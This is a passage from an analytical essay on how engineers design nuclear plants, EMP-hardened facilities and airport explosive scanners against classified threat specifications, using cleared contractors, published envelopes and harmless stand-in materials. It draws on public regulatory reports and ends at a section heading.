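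### The 2026 sunset clause

In April 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to insert expiry dates into many of its regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) was to take effect on January 8, 2026, unless the agency received significant adverse comments. It did receive some on the aircraft requirement, and on the day the rest was due to take effect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) removed that part. (The article in Reason treats the requirement as one that the NRC rolled back in January, which is wrong.)

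The agency tried again three months later. *The Sunset Rule* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026) will end 10 CFR 50.150 on April 8, 2027, unless the agency extends it. The agency must first let the public comment on the costs and benefits. It can then set a new date up to five years ahead, and may extend the requirement more than once.

The requirement therefore remains in force, although it now has an expiry date. The NRC's inspection page, last updated in August 2026, still describes it as applying to new applicants. In *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule*, Morgan Lewis also reads the April rule as leaving the requirement in place until at least the expiry date.

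The significant adverse comments came in six submissions from three private citizens, state agencies in Nevada and New York, and the Institute for Policy Integrity, an academic organisation. Several commenters argued that ending the requirement would weaken safety standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that it had never considered the requirement necessary for adequate protection. It added that applicants must still assess aircraft hazards when they choose a site, and must still plan for large fires and explosions. But it acknowledged that some designers would no longer have to consider a deliberate crash at the design stage.

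Commenters had also objected that fire planning deals with an event after it happens, whereas the aircraft requirement changes the building beforehand. The NRC agreed that the two have "slightly different objectives". The difference seems larger than that, because in 2009 the agency justified the aircraft requirement by saying that design improvements might be even more effective than the operator actions it relied on at existing plants.

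Another commenter warned that companies could remove the aircraft analysis from the basis of their existing licences. The NRC agreed that some companies could change features they had relied on to withstand a crash, but said they would first have to evaluate the safety effects under its general procedure for plant changes.

The NRC also accepted that it must formally compare costs and benefits before ending the requirement, and promised to do so. Its preliminary view is that the costs are no longer justified. The 2009 estimate assumed large reactors whose strong containments already offered good protection, so most of the expense was for analysis. Many newer designs are smaller, and some may not need such a containment because they are less likely to release radioactive material. Protecting them against an airliner could cost much more. The agency also argues that better airport security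 and hardened cockpit doors have made an attack less likely.

The lack of a strong containment is also a reason to keep the requirement, since a reactor without one has less inherent protection from a crash. The NRC recognises this but expects smaller sites and safer reactor designs to make up for at least part of the difference. Whether they do probably depends on the design, and 10 CFR 50.150 requires each designer to answer that question for their own.

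If the requirement lapses, future designers may also lose access to the restricted parameters. The NRC shared the parameters so that designers could perform the assessment. Without the requirement, a vendor would have to show some other need to know them.

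## Cleared contractors and a Chinese reactor design in the United Kingdom

Mitsubishi and AREVA, though foreign companies, could read the restricted details of the US aircraft impact. China General Nuclear Power Corporation (CGN), a Chinese state company, faced a stricter rule when it sought British acceptance of its UK HPR1000 reactor. The UK's design basis threat (DBT) was then a document called the Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities (Planning) Assumptions (NIMCA). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's civil nuclear regulator, wrote in its *Step 2 Assessment of the Security of UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2018) that NIMCA carried a national caveat and "cannot be released to non-UK citizens". ONR still expected the applicant to assess the design against NIMCA, so the applicant used UK contractors to do this.

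### The applicant and its contractors

ONR examined the reactor through generic design assessment, a process for judging a standard design before an operator applies to build it on a particular site. Vendors enter the process voluntarily and pay ONR under a contract. CGN, General Nuclear International and the French power company EDF applied together through General Nuclear System, a company registered in the UK. The caveat depended on citizenship, so it excluded EDF's French engineers as well as CGN's Chinese ones.

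In this case the UK government was the threat custodian, ONR was the assessor and CGN was the design owner. The operator would be whichever company later obtained a site licence.

CGN based the design on Unit 3 of its Fangchenggang plant, then under construction in China. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Assessment of Security for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) explains that the Chinese plant's security arrangements were not based on the UK threat, so the applicant's security team had to build its case from first principles.

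ONR published little about how the contractors worked. In 2018 its inspector called the mechanism effective, but did not name the contractors or describe how they divided the work with CGN. The inspector visited the experts the applicant had appointed to develop its methods, and ONR's specialists in personnel and information security checked how the applicant would protect Sensitive Nuclear Information (SNI). The inspector also asked the applicant to set criteria for who counted as a qualified threat expert, and to show that the people doing the work met them. This was sensible because a design owner who is not allowed to see the threat information cannot directly check whether its expert has understood it.

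### From radioactive inventory to vital areas

The security team first gathered information on the plant's layout, radioactive inventory, safety functions and control systems from the applicant's design documents, and used drawings and a three-dimensional model to locate equipment. The team also wrote a "threat interpretation" defining the physical and cyber threats it would apply to this reactor. This document drew on the DBT and, for cyber attacks, on other sources such as ONR's assessment of cyber threats to the civil nuclear sector.

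The aim was to identify vital areas, places where sabotage could expose the public to more radiation than the government considers acceptable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes a five-phase method.

| Phase | Work | Use of the DBT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the radioactive material and drop items that could not cause an unacceptable dose | Not needed |
| 2 | Find equipment whose sabotage could cause a release, alone or in combination, and locate it | Not needed |
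| 3 | Interpret the DBT for this reactor | Direct |
| 4 | Decide which acts of sabotage the attackers could carry out | Direct |
| 5 | Calculate the doses and mark vital areas on floor plans | Through the results of phase 4 |

In phase 1, the team was deliberately pessimistic. It assumed that an item of radioactive material turned entirely into breathable vapour and that nothing filtered the vapour before it reached the site boundary, 500 metres away. If the dose was still below the government's lower threshold, the team could safely ignore the item.

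For example, suppose a cooling system has two pumps in separate rooms, and either pump can keep the fuel cool. In phase 2, the team would record the loss of both pumps as a potential sabotage combination. In phase 4, it would work out the attackers' likely routes and whether they could reach both rooms and wreck both pumps. If they could, the combination would be credible. The team would then calculate the resulting dose and, if it was high enough, mark both rooms as "indirect" vital areas, because an attacker would have to hit both. A room where one act could cause the release would be a "direct" vital area. Doses above an upper threshold put a room in a higher category, which calls for stronger protection.

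The UK government treats every threat in the DBT as certain to occur, in any combination, so in phase 4 the team considered only whether the attackers were capable of an attack, not how likely it was. The team also assumed that the plant had lost outside power, and it did not count existing security measures as protection.

This order of work suits a design owner who is not allowed to see the threat information. Phases 1 and 2 depend heavily on knowledge of the reactor, which CGN's engineers had, and do not require access to the DBT. Someone who has read the DBT is needed only after those phases. ONR did not publish who carried out each phase, so the applicant may not have divided the work this way.

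### What returned to the designers

The designers received the security team's results mainly as locations to protect and proposed changes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reports that the team told design engineers where safety equipment had to be protected from sabotage. The team also held workshops for core staff on its risk assessments and took part in the applicant's general process for modifying the design. The vital area study identified several modifications, and a separate document listed these and commitments for the future operator. One modification dealt with a conflict between security and evacuation routes.

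The Office for Nuclear Regulation did not publish details of the physical changes, but they might resemble the examples in its guidance to inspectors. *Secure by Design* (2023) mentions a small alteration to limit access to cooling pipes, a fuel crane that is harder to interfere with, and a building layout that keeps a vehicle bomb at a distance. The designer can make such changes cheaply while the plant is still being designed.

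For cyber threats, the team followed a separate method with seven steps:

1. Identify the important control systems and assign each a security level.
2. Identify their vulnerabilities.
3. Apply the cyber part of the threat interpretation.
4. Assess the risk without extra protection.
5. Choose the protective outcomes and controls.
6. Assess the remaining risk.
7. Consider combinations.

The team identified eight main systems and six others connected to them, including those for reactor protection and the main control room. In the fifth step, it compared the required protection with the attackers' assumed skill. It took most of its controls from published international standards and wrote them into a requirements specification. The applicant then carried many of them into the specifications for individual systems. A control engineer could therefore work from a written requirement, such as a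 restriction on access, without reading the DBT.

Cyber protection was easier to pass on partly because much of it did not depend on secret information. ONR's inspector assumed that anyone who gains access to a computer system can alter it, and that an unauthorised change will eventually happen. The inspector wanted the design to let the operator detect the change and recover. The applicant removed some unsuitable connections between systems after ONR's inspectors objected to them. By the end, it had given a future operator more detailed requirements for cyber protection than for physical protection.

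### The regulator's objections and conclusion

Late in the third of the assessment's four steps, the inspector found several shortfalls in the method for identifying vital areas and its supporting arrangements. ONR raised a regulatory observation, RO-UKHPR1000-0025, formally requesting adequate written procedures and a new study covering all six of the reactor's operating states, from full power to a cold shutdown with the fuel removed. The applicant revised the method and submitted a new vital area report, which at first covered the power and hot shutdown states. In the 2022 report, the inspector judged that the method was workable, the applicant had applied it adequately, and the study now considered all the operating states.

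The applicant had also left certain DBT threats out of an early version of the threat assessment without sufficient justification. When the inspector objected, the applicant accepted that these threats and combinations of them were relevant, and put them back. It still excluded some others, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation accepted because the assessment covered only the central reactor buildings, where a large, strong containment structure could resist certain attacks. A future operator will have to reconsider the excluded threats for buildings outside that structure.

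The team also simplified its treatment of explosions. It assumed that any equipment exposed to a highly energetic event would fail, and did not calculate the effects of blast and shock. The inspector recorded this as a minor shortfall for the site-specific stage. The assumption is cautious about equipment inside the blast, but only a proper calculation could show how far the damage would extend.

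ONR left five formal findings, all for the future licensee to resolve:

- AF-UKHPR1000-0045: extend the cyber risk assessment to all important control systems and the connections between them.
- AF-UKHPR1000-0046: resolve the remaining cyber vulnerabilities, including through changes proposed during the assessment.
- AF-UKHPR1000-0047: finish checking systems against the cyber requirements. The applicant had done this for only two of the eight main systems.
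- AF-UKHPR1000-0054: show that each control protects the main system. In one case the applicant had cited protection on a maintenance workstation as evidence for a control on the system itself.
- AF-UKHPR1000-0055: reserve enough space and support for security equipment.

None of these stopped the inspector from finding the security case adequate and recommending that ONR grant a design acceptance confirmation, its formal acceptance of the generic design. This is reasonable evidence that a cleared contractor can produce an analysis a regulator will accept. It is weaker evidence that the resulting plant would be secure, since the inspector worked from samples and many protective measures were still only concepts.

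### What CGN may have learned

ONR's two security assessments do not establish what CGN's own staff saw. They refer throughout to the "requesting party", a term that covers CGN, EDF, General Nuclear System and, in practice, the people working for them. The inspector's statement that the requesting party applied the DBT therefore doesn't show that anyone employed by CGN read it.

ONR's list of references shows that it filed the threat interpretation and the annex that applied it to the reactor under a separate Cheltenham reference, and the vital area plans and proposed modifications in its ordinary records system. This suggests that ONR handled the threat documents differently, but it doesn't show who on the applicant's side held copies.

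Foreign applicants can receive some protected information. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Guidance on the Security Assessment of Generic New Nuclear Reactor Designs* (2021) tells inspectors to share unpublished annexes containing sensitive nuclear information with applicants. CGN could therefore have received sensitive conclusions about its own reactor without receiving NIMCA. The published version of General Nuclear System's *Generic Security Report*, the applicant's own account of its security case, omits material that the company removed in the interests of national security.

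Even without NIMCA, the conclusions could reveal something about the threat. In the pump example, CGN's engineers could work out for themselves that losing both pumps would be dangerous. If they then learned that the security team had dropped this combination in phase 4, they could infer that the attackers in the DBT were unable to reach or destroy both. Comparing the complete lists from phases 2 and 4 would reveal more, because it would show the approximate limits of the attackers' capabilities. Little would leak if nearly every combination proved credible, which is plausible when the government requires the team to consider every threat in any combination.

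A single request from the security team is usually ambiguous. A thicker wall might be there to resist explosives, slow down intruders or contain a fire. But if the team specified the wall's strength and its distance from the road, a structural engineer could estimate the size of the bomb the team had in mind. Several such requests for the same building would narrow the estimate further.

Letting designers propose the solution could help limit this. The security team could tell them that an intruder must not be able to disable both pumps from one corridor, and leave them to choose between a wall, a new route and a different location. The designers would learn about a weakness in their own plant, but little about how many attackers the DBT assumes or what tools those attackers carry. Combining security changes with safety changes, where both are useful, also helps because it makes the reason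 for the resulting design harder to guess. ONR already encourages safety and security teams to work together, although it does so to avoid conflicts between their requirements.

Keeping NIMCA from CGN does not address every risk a foreign vendor might pose. The General Nuclear System report lists "hostile state actor" among its abbreviations, so the company evidently considered attacks by governments. A vendor owned by a foreign state could in principle be pressured to hide a weakness in the equipment, and it wouldn't need NIMCA to do so. Independent testing addresses that concern more directly. The inspector praised the applicant's strategy for such testing, but the applicant left the detailed work to the future licensee.

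### Looking after a feature without knowing its purpose

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects engineers and designers to understand a plant's vulnerabilities and to look for engineering solutions together. It also advises that a team from several disciplines, with a detailed understanding of both the threat and the design, should do the analysis. A cleared contractor can help the team as a whole meet this expectation, but the team's knowledge remains divided between the contractor, who knows what the attackers can do, and the designer, who knows what else moving a wall would change.

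A designer can understand a vulnerability without knowing the attackers' exact capabilities. Suppose CGN's engineers add a wall between the two pump rooms. They can know that it stops one intruder from reaching both pumps easily, and that any new opening would weaken it, without knowing how many intruders the design basis threat assumes. That is enough for them to maintain the wall and recognise most changes that would defeat its purpose.

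If nobody explains the wall, a fire engineer might add an exit through it for good safety reasons and give an attacker a shorter route. The drawings should therefore identify the wall as a security feature, state the property that engineers must preserve, and name a cleared person to consult before anyone changes it. At the project level, ONR similarly expects the applicant's security specialists to be involved in the modification process, and its own inspectors to verify that changes made for safety or environmental reasons take account of security.

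Some decisions still require knowing why a barrier was specified. Like the museum's door maker, CGN's engineers could not easily propose a cheaper barrier without knowing what it had to stop. If the government revises the DBT, someone must also decide whether the wall is now too weak or no longer necessary. The design has a claimed life of at least 60 years, and the threat document changed during the assessment. The 2018 report refers to the 2017/2018 review of NIMCA, and the 2022 report relies on a UK DBT dated November 2019. The applicant's method requires a new review of vital areas when the DBT, layout, inventory or safety case changes.

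A future UK licensee would be better placed to carry out that review than CGN. It would have to use the DBT to design and evaluate protection for its site, so it would need people who could read the DBT. Those people could find out why the wall was there if the contractor had recorded the reason and the applicant had passed on the record. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for this transfer of knowledge towards the end of the assessment.

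Like the door maker, CGN might undo the improvement in its next design, perhaps one for customers outside the UK. A later British buyer could then get a reactor with the weakness that the first assessment had corrected. ONR could catch it in another assessment, but only after CGN had completed the new design. Briefly explaining the vulnerability to CGN, without describing the attackers' capabilities, would make this less likely and should reveal little about the threat.

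### Responsibility for the contractor's mistakes

The applicant wrongly excluded some threats, an error that the design owner might not notice. If only cleared UK specialists could read the DBT, CGN's engineers could not compare the interpretation of the threat with the original. ONR's inspector could, and objected. The arrangement therefore depends on the regulator having independent access to the threat information, because a contractor's work would otherwise be almost impossible to check.

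The check is not completely independent. ONR advises applicants as their documents develop, which it expects to prevent surprises at the end. Regular advice probably produces a better security case, but the inspector may also get used to the contractor's way of reading the threat. If both misunderstand it, the design owner cannot correct them. Another cleared reviewer who had not helped develop the interpretation would reduce this risk. For part of the cyber work, ONR did use its own contractor, Capgemini Engineering, which reported on relevant attackers and what they might sabotage, but ONR made the final judgement itself.

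Formal responsibility passes from the applicant to the licensee as the project develops. During the assessment, the applicant is responsible for what it submits, including its contractors' work. But the process is voluntary, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation notes that it does not regulate the applicant except under the rules on protecting sensitive nuclear information. Once there is a nuclear site, the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require the responsible person there to have an approved security plan. The licensee therefore has to deal with a weakness in the plant even if it was introduced by a contractor the licensee never hired.

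The licensee can repeat the analysis, and ONR expects it to do more work on vital areas for the actual site. But an error found then could be expensive to fix if it affects the position of a building or the strength of a wall. Whether the licensee could recover the cost from the vendor or the contractor would depend on their contracts. The parties would be wise to settle this before the contractor starts, because the design owner is agreeing to pay for changes whose reasons it may not be allowed to examine.

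### Current guidance and other designs

The arrangement CGN and its partners made for one reactor is now the expected procedure. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a foreign applicant to use a UK-based contractor "with the right clearances" to apply the DBT. The same guidance requires the applicant to have "ready access" to the DBT, which makes sense for a foreign company only if access through its contractor counts. ONR also tells applicants to settle how they will manage and exchange SNI before the assessment begins. It warns that a foreign regulator's approval may not be enough, because that regulator's country may assume a different threat or accept different risks. ONR issued this version of the guidance in May 2021 and scheduled its next review for May 2026.

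Hitachi-GE, the Japanese company behind the UK ABWR, would probably have faced a similar restriction on its foreign staff. ONR accepted that reactor in 2017, but the UK HPR1000 was the first design it assessed fully under the security principles it published that year, so the two cases are not closely comparable. Rolls-Royce SMR, a British company that has put its small modular reactor through the same process, should find the nationality rule easier to satisfy because it can in principle use its own cleared British engineers both to read the DBT and to help design the protection against it. It would still need an arrangement like CGN's wherever foreign staff or suppliers design parts of the plant that depend on the DBT.

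## Replacing the secret threat with a specification or a stand-in

The contractors who worked on CGN's reactor interpreted a secret threat for one design. When many firms must design against the same threat, its custodian can interpret it once and publish the result, either as a derived requirement (numbers to meet) or as a stand-in (something harmless to practise on). Designers of any nationality can use either, but they cannot check it against the original threat.

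### A secret pulse and a public building standard

A nuclear weapon that explodes about 30 kilometres or more above the ground can expose much of a continent to a strong electromagnetic pulse. Engineers divide the pulse into three parts, called E1, E2 and E3. E1 lasts well under a microsecond and can damage electronics directly or through attached cables. E2 resembles the fields from nearby lightning. E3 can last for minutes and drives currents through long power lines, which may overheat transformers or black out a region.

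The US military's description of these pulses, MIL-STD-2169, is classified Secret, and a contractor who wants a copy needs the endorsement of the defence office handling its contract. Most people who build a protected command centre can do without it. The Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), known as MIL-STD-188-125-1, translates the secret threat into construction requirements that anyone may read. (C4I stands for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence.)

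The builder puts the essential equipment inside a continuous metal enclosure and protects every point where something passes through it. For a commercial power cable, testers inject a pulse of 2,500 amperes, about half a microsecond long, outside the enclosure, and no more than 10 amperes may get through. They also inject 250 amperes for three to five milliseconds, which must not damage the protective device. The section of a water pipe that crosses the wall must be metal, and narrow and long enough to weaken radio waves at 1 gigahertz by at least 80 decibels, a ten-thousandfold reduction in field strength. An electrician can fit the filter, and a plumber the pipe, without knowing the size or height of the explosion.

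A reader can learn something about the threat from these numbers, because the injected pulses are meant to resemble what a real pulse would cause. But the current in a cable also depends on the cable's length and position, so it is hard to infer a particular weapon from 2,500 amperes.

In addition to using numerical requirements, the Department of Defense normally has government testers expose the working facility to simulated pulses. If essential equipment fails even though the enclosure meets every requirement, the builder must add more protection. These tests would catch some omissions that a designer working only from the specification could not notice. Antennas need separate treatment because they must stay outside the enclosure, and whoever protects them probably needs to know more about the actual pulse.

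The standard also lists official labels and tags for "hardness critical" items, the parts that protect against the pulse. A label like this could warn CGN's hypothetical fire engineer not to cut an exit through the wall.

### Benchmarks for the power grid

Power companies mostly work outside defence contracts and need a public description of the pulse itself. The main one is IEC 61000-2-9, an international standard first published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 1996. Its second edition, *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)* (2025), shows pulses for three typical cases and a single composite curve fitted to them. The equipment vendor APELC says that another US military standard, MIL-STD-464C, uses the IEC waveform as an unclassified version of the secret one.

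In January 2021 the US government recommended the 1996 E1 curve for testing civilian infrastructure. The energy secretary at the time, Brouillette (2021), in *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks for Use in Assessing Susceptibilities*, gave the electric field after *t* seconds as:

E(t) = 50 kV/m × 1.3 × (e^(−40,000,000t) − e^(−600,000,000t))

The field reaches its peak of 50 kilovolts per metre after about five nanoseconds and stays above half that value for 23 nanoseconds. Designers need the whole curve because the peak alone does not determine how much energy the pulse delivers. Another waveform in Brouillette's historical comparison has the same peak but lasts 184 nanoseconds and delivers nearly eight times as much energy per square metre.

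Brouillette also set benchmarks for the two main parts of E3, the blast and the heave, at 80 and 50 volts per kilometre. All these peaks are twice the threat the Department of Energy then estimated. The margin allows for model errors and stronger pulses than expected, and the government wanted the waveforms to cover infrastructure that might last 30 to 50 years. Brouillette stressed that the benchmarks were not hardening standards. The memo names the military standard, by then MIL-STD-2169C, but defers discussing its values with civilian companies until "when/if deemed appropriate".

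The Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023) gives both levels for E1, 25 kilovolts per metre for existing threats and 50 for possible future ones. Owners estimate the voltage or current that would reach a device, test how much the device can take, and compare the two with some margin. The department advises them to ask specialist laboratories for help rather than try to become experts in nuclear weapons effects, which takes years and requires data that are not public. The waveforms are public, but the finished assessments need protection, presumably because the assessments show which equipment would fail.

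### The dispute over severity

Congress's expert commission on electromagnetic pulse attack thought the public figures for E3 were much too low. In its *Recommended E3 HEMP Heave Electric Field Waveform for the Critical Infrastructures* (2017), the commission complained that the military's worst-case waveforms were "not available for commercial use". It therefore built a substitute from open data.

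The commission started with magnetic fields that Soviet scientists had measured on the ground during two nuclear tests over Kazakhstan in 1962, and calculated the electric fields they would produce in ground of a given conductivity. The instruments had not been where the fields were strongest, so the commission scaled the results up to 66 volts per kilometre. It then adjusted for latitude, because the heave is stronger nearer the geomagnetic equator, and got 85 volts per kilometre for the southern part of the continental United States, 102 for Hawaii and 38 for Alaska. It did not claim that these were absolute worst cases.

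On this basis the commission said that estimates by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, and others were too low by at least a factor of three. It rejected the claim that equipment meeting the grid's solar storm standard of 8 volts per kilometre would also survive E3. It considered further studies unnecessary and wanted the Department of Defense to share what the department already knew.

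The January 2021 benchmark left the matter unsettled. It sets the heave at 50 volts per kilometre, and the Department of Energy puts the existing threat at 25 volts per kilometre, less than a third of the commission's main figure. Latitude explains some of the difference, because the department's value is for 40 degrees north. EPRI, whose estimates the commission had attacked, prepared the department's 2023 guide. The lower figure may still be right, but outsiders who suspect industry influence have no good way to check.

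There is also evidence that public waveforms are too severe in most places. In *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats*, a review for Congress, Humphreys (2022) reports that unclassified descriptions usually give one waveform or a generic map of peak strength. They omit details such as the direction of the electric field, so researchers have to guess them. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, found that including such details would often lead to "a lesser consequence". In one of its studies, the peak voltages on power lines averaged about 55 per cent of the worst case.

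Both complaints could be right, because a single waveform can overstate the pulse at most substations and still understate it at the worst one. Humphreys reproduces Defense Department figures in which a one-megaton weapon at its most effective altitude produces an E1 peak of 57 kilovolts per metre, somewhat above the benchmark, while a ten-kiloton weapon produces 18.

The difference could affect what power companies buy. EPRI concluded in 2019 that E3 might cause regional blackouts but only limited heat damage to large transformers. The EMP Commission thought a widespread, lasting grid collapse was likely in many scenarios. They disagreed about more than the strength of the pulse, and Humphreys suggests that selective declassification would only partly reduce the uncertainty. Still, an official who has read MIL-STD-2169C could compare it directly with the public benchmarks, while everyone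 else has to argue from Soviet measurements from 1962.

### How tightly to draw an envelope

An envelope is a set of limits that covers every real threat without listing any of them. It works best when it is loose, but that makes the design more expensive. Suppose the museum's secret cutter has three settings, which deliver 10 kilowatts of heat for 2 minutes, 6 kilowatts for 5 minutes, or 3 kilowatts for 9 minutes. Suppose also that the cost of the plate beside the lock depends on the total heat it must absorb (power multiplied by time). The three settings deliver 20, 30 and 27 kilowatt-minutes, so a door maker who knew them would build for 30.

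If the police require the plate to withstand 12 kilowatts for 10 minutes, the door maker can't work out the cutter's settings. But the plate must then absorb 120 kilowatt-minutes, four times as much as the cutter can deliver. Most of the excess comes from combining a high power with a long duration, which no setting does. The result is as unrealistic as the composite attacker that the IAEA warns against.

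| Published requirement | Heat to design for (kW-minutes) | Multiple of the real maximum | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 kW for 10 minutes | 120 | 4 | Rough upper limits on power and duration |
| 10 kW for 9 minutes | 90 | 3 | The exact highest power and longest duration, if the reader knows there is no margin |
| Two separate tests: 12 kW for 5 minutes, and 6 kW for 10 minutes | 60 | 2 | The cutter cannot exceed 6 kW for more than 5 minutes |
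| The three real settings | 30 | 1 | Everything |

Trimming the single envelope to 10 kilowatts for 9 minutes saves a quarter of the cost but may reveal two exact figures. Splitting it into two tests seems much better, because it saves half the cost and reveals only that the cutter can't sustain high power for long. The military's building standard similarly uses 2,500 amperes for its short pulse and 250 for its longer one. A single test at the higher current for the longer duration would put ten times as much charge through the filter as the 250-ampere pulse does.

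The police should also be careful about explaining their margin. If they say that 12 kilowatts includes an extra 20 per cent, anyone can calculate that the real figure is 10. The Department of Energy published its margin, but it was evidently willing to publish its estimate of the threat as well. Revisions can also give information away. If the requirement suddenly rises to 16 kilowatts, burglars may guess that someone has told the police about a better cutter.

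The extra steel isn't entirely wasted. A burglar with a new tool that delivers 8 kilowatts for 8 minutes, or 64 kilowatt-minutes, would defeat a plate built for 60 but not one built for 120. A custodian who expects the threat to grow can reasonably make everyone pay for some of this protection now. The Department of Energy's doubled figures also leave room for future threats, but they are for testing and don't require anyone to buy protection. Cost limits how much a custodian can demand. *Applying the IEC SC 77C Standards* (In Compliance Magazine) observes that commercial companies normally can't afford to protect all their electronics as the military does.

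### Saline, rubber and clay in place of explosives

An envelope of two or three numbers is of little use to someone writing software to find explosives in luggage. Airports scan bags with X-ray computed tomography (CT), which produces a three-dimensional image of the density of a bag's contents, and a developer needs many such images. ALERT, a research centre at Northeastern University funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, supplied images of harmless materials instead of explosives. According to its *CT Datasets*, ALERT chose targets that would present problems similar to those that scanner manufacturers face with explosives.

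This brought in people who had never worked on detecting bombs. Silevitch, the centre's director, told Northeastern Global News that the university won the work "in an area where we had no prior experience", because looking for a bomb in a suitcase is much like looking for a tumour in a body.

One project asked researchers to produce clearer images from about 100 scans of suitcases containing water, saline, rubber sheets and glass beads. The beads were there to test how well a method preserved texture. A later project addressed the delay between discovering a new explosive and installing software that can detect it. In *Adaptive Automated Threat Recognition (AATR)*, Martz and Crawford considered this delay too long and proposed software that would adapt itself when given a new machine-readable specification.

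For this adaptive project, ALERT provided 188 scans containing clay, saline and rubber for development. It withheld another 101 containing materials called m1 to m4, which it described by ranges of density. The scans came from a medical CT scanner. The participants included Durham University, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and two groups at Purdue University. Ye and Bouman presented one of the Purdue systems in *Adaptive Automatic Target Recognition for CT-Based Object Detection Systems*. Kak and Manerikar presented the other and tested how changes in the required mass, thickness and detection rate affected it.

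Durham's software could adapt in two ways. It could widen the range of densities that it treated as suspicious, or it could add a bonus to the probability that an object was the material it was looking for. Both catch more targets and usually cause more false alarms. ALERT (2018) published these results:

| Material | Highest detection rate | False alarms at that setting | Detection with about 10% false alarms |
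|---|---|---|---|
| Saline | 90% | 19% | 83% |
| Rubber | 93% | 18% | 85% |
| Clay | 94% | 3% | 94% |

For m1, one of the withheld materials, the project required 90 per cent detection with 10 per cent false alarms. Durham's software would have met that target for clay but not for saline or rubber. All three were development materials, so the rates in the table are probably better than the software would achieve on an unfamiliar material.

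The participants made cautious claims about real explosives. Paglieroni, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018), in *LLNL Presentation for ALERT AATR Program Review*, noted that they had considered only saline, clay and rubber, but that a user could define the targets as explosives, drugs or other contraband. This describes what the software accepts as input and doesn't show that it would find a bomb. ALERT was even franker about the project on clearer images, concluding that it had "only showed" that better detection might be possible.

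The adaptive approach does have an advantage for secrecy. Developers can build and debug the software on clay, and a cleared official can enter the explosive's properties afterwards, so the developers never need the secret specification. ALERT envisaged an emergency in which intelligence warned of a new explosive and officials accepted a high rate of false alarms to get some protection quickly.

### When a stand-in misleads the designer

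A stand-in fails when the design relies on a feature that the real threat lacks. For example, some of ALERT's rubber was in sheets. Software trained only on sheets might learn to look for flat objects. It would then score very well on rubber but miss an explosive moulded into a block.

US government guidelines guard against this mistake by prohibiting shape as a criterion for detecting explosives. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Automated Threat Recognition For Aviation Security Applications* describes software that follows this rule by classifying the material in small neighbourhoods of the image. One version learns only from statistics about the target material, which helps it adapt quickly to new explosives. Another uses neural networks, which are more powerful but need far more training data, which someone has to obtain for each new threat.

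Texture is harder to deal with. Researchers on the imaging project worried that smoothing away flaws in an image might also change the texture of the objects in it. If the real explosive had a distinctive texture and the stand-in did not, a developer could remove a useful clue and see the test scores improve. ALERT pointed out that even clearer images could make detection software perform worse, because manufacturers tune it to the images their scanners already produce.

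A custodian can reduce these risks by varying every feature that the stand-in doesn't reliably share with the real threat. One early ALERT collection varied the size, density and orientation of about 900 objects in luggage, as well as the packing around them. But choosing which features to vary requires knowledge of the explosive, and a developer can learn from the choice. If the samples differ in shape but all have nearly the same density, the developer can infer that the explosive probably has that density.

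Stand-ins therefore involve much the same compromise as envelopes. On ALERT's scale, m1 covered densities from 380 to 525 and m2 only those from 770 to 810. If these had described real explosives, m2's range would have revealed much more about the explosive, while m1's would have caused more false alarms because more ordinary belongings would fall inside it. Certification against real explosives should expose a badly chosen stand-in, but a developer whose software fails certification may find nothing wrong with it when testing it on clay.

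## Testing against undisclosed threats, and what the results reveal

Software that can find clay and saline in luggage must eventually be tested on real explosives, without its developers present. The test is undisclosed, and the developers receive only some form of result. With enough results, they may still work out part of the threat, or tune the software until it scores well without getting any better at detecting explosives.

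### Who knows what an airport scanner must detect

In the United States, the threat custodian for airport scanners is the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which writes a classified detection standard for each type of scanner. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a standard for explosives specifies the smallest mass the scanner must detect, the range of densities the material may have, the minimum detection rate and the maximum false alarm rate.

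When a new homemade explosive appears, government scientists prepare samples from several recipes and scan them. They may also detonate some to compare the blast with that of a known explosive. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then maps the samples by density and effective atomic number, which is an average over the elements in the mixture. TSA decides the final boundary of this map, and developers use it to write software that recognises materials inside the boundary.

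Officials cannot always explain the resulting figures. A senior TSA official told GAO that he had ordered more blast tests because the values in an earlier standard looked more conservative than expected, and no document showed how his predecessors had arrived at them. A manufacturer outside the agency is unlikely to spot a mistake like that.

Some of a manufacturer's staff can read the requirements. For machines that detect traces of explosives, the Federal Register (2002) offered the complete certification plan to vendors with a security clearance and a need to know. Vendors authorised to see only sensitive security information, which is protected but unclassified, could have a version without the classified parts. For X-ray and CT scanners, TSA's *AT/CT QPL* (2017) limited the restricted documents to people cleared through TSA's own process, whatever other clearances they held.

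Europe has a similar rule. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2016) describes performance standards that the Commission develops and shares only with people and companies with a clearance and a need to know. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 states, runs the common tests, and ECAC (2025) tells manufacturers to request the requirements from their national authorities. Seven test centres take part, including an American one. TSA joined in June 2025, according to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*.

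A company may therefore have a few cleared employees who know the standard and many engineers who don't. Even the cleared employees learn little about the individual test bags. ECAC gives manufacturers a summary of its test method that leaves out the performance requirements and confidential details, and does not let them attend the test.

### What a manufacturer hears after failing

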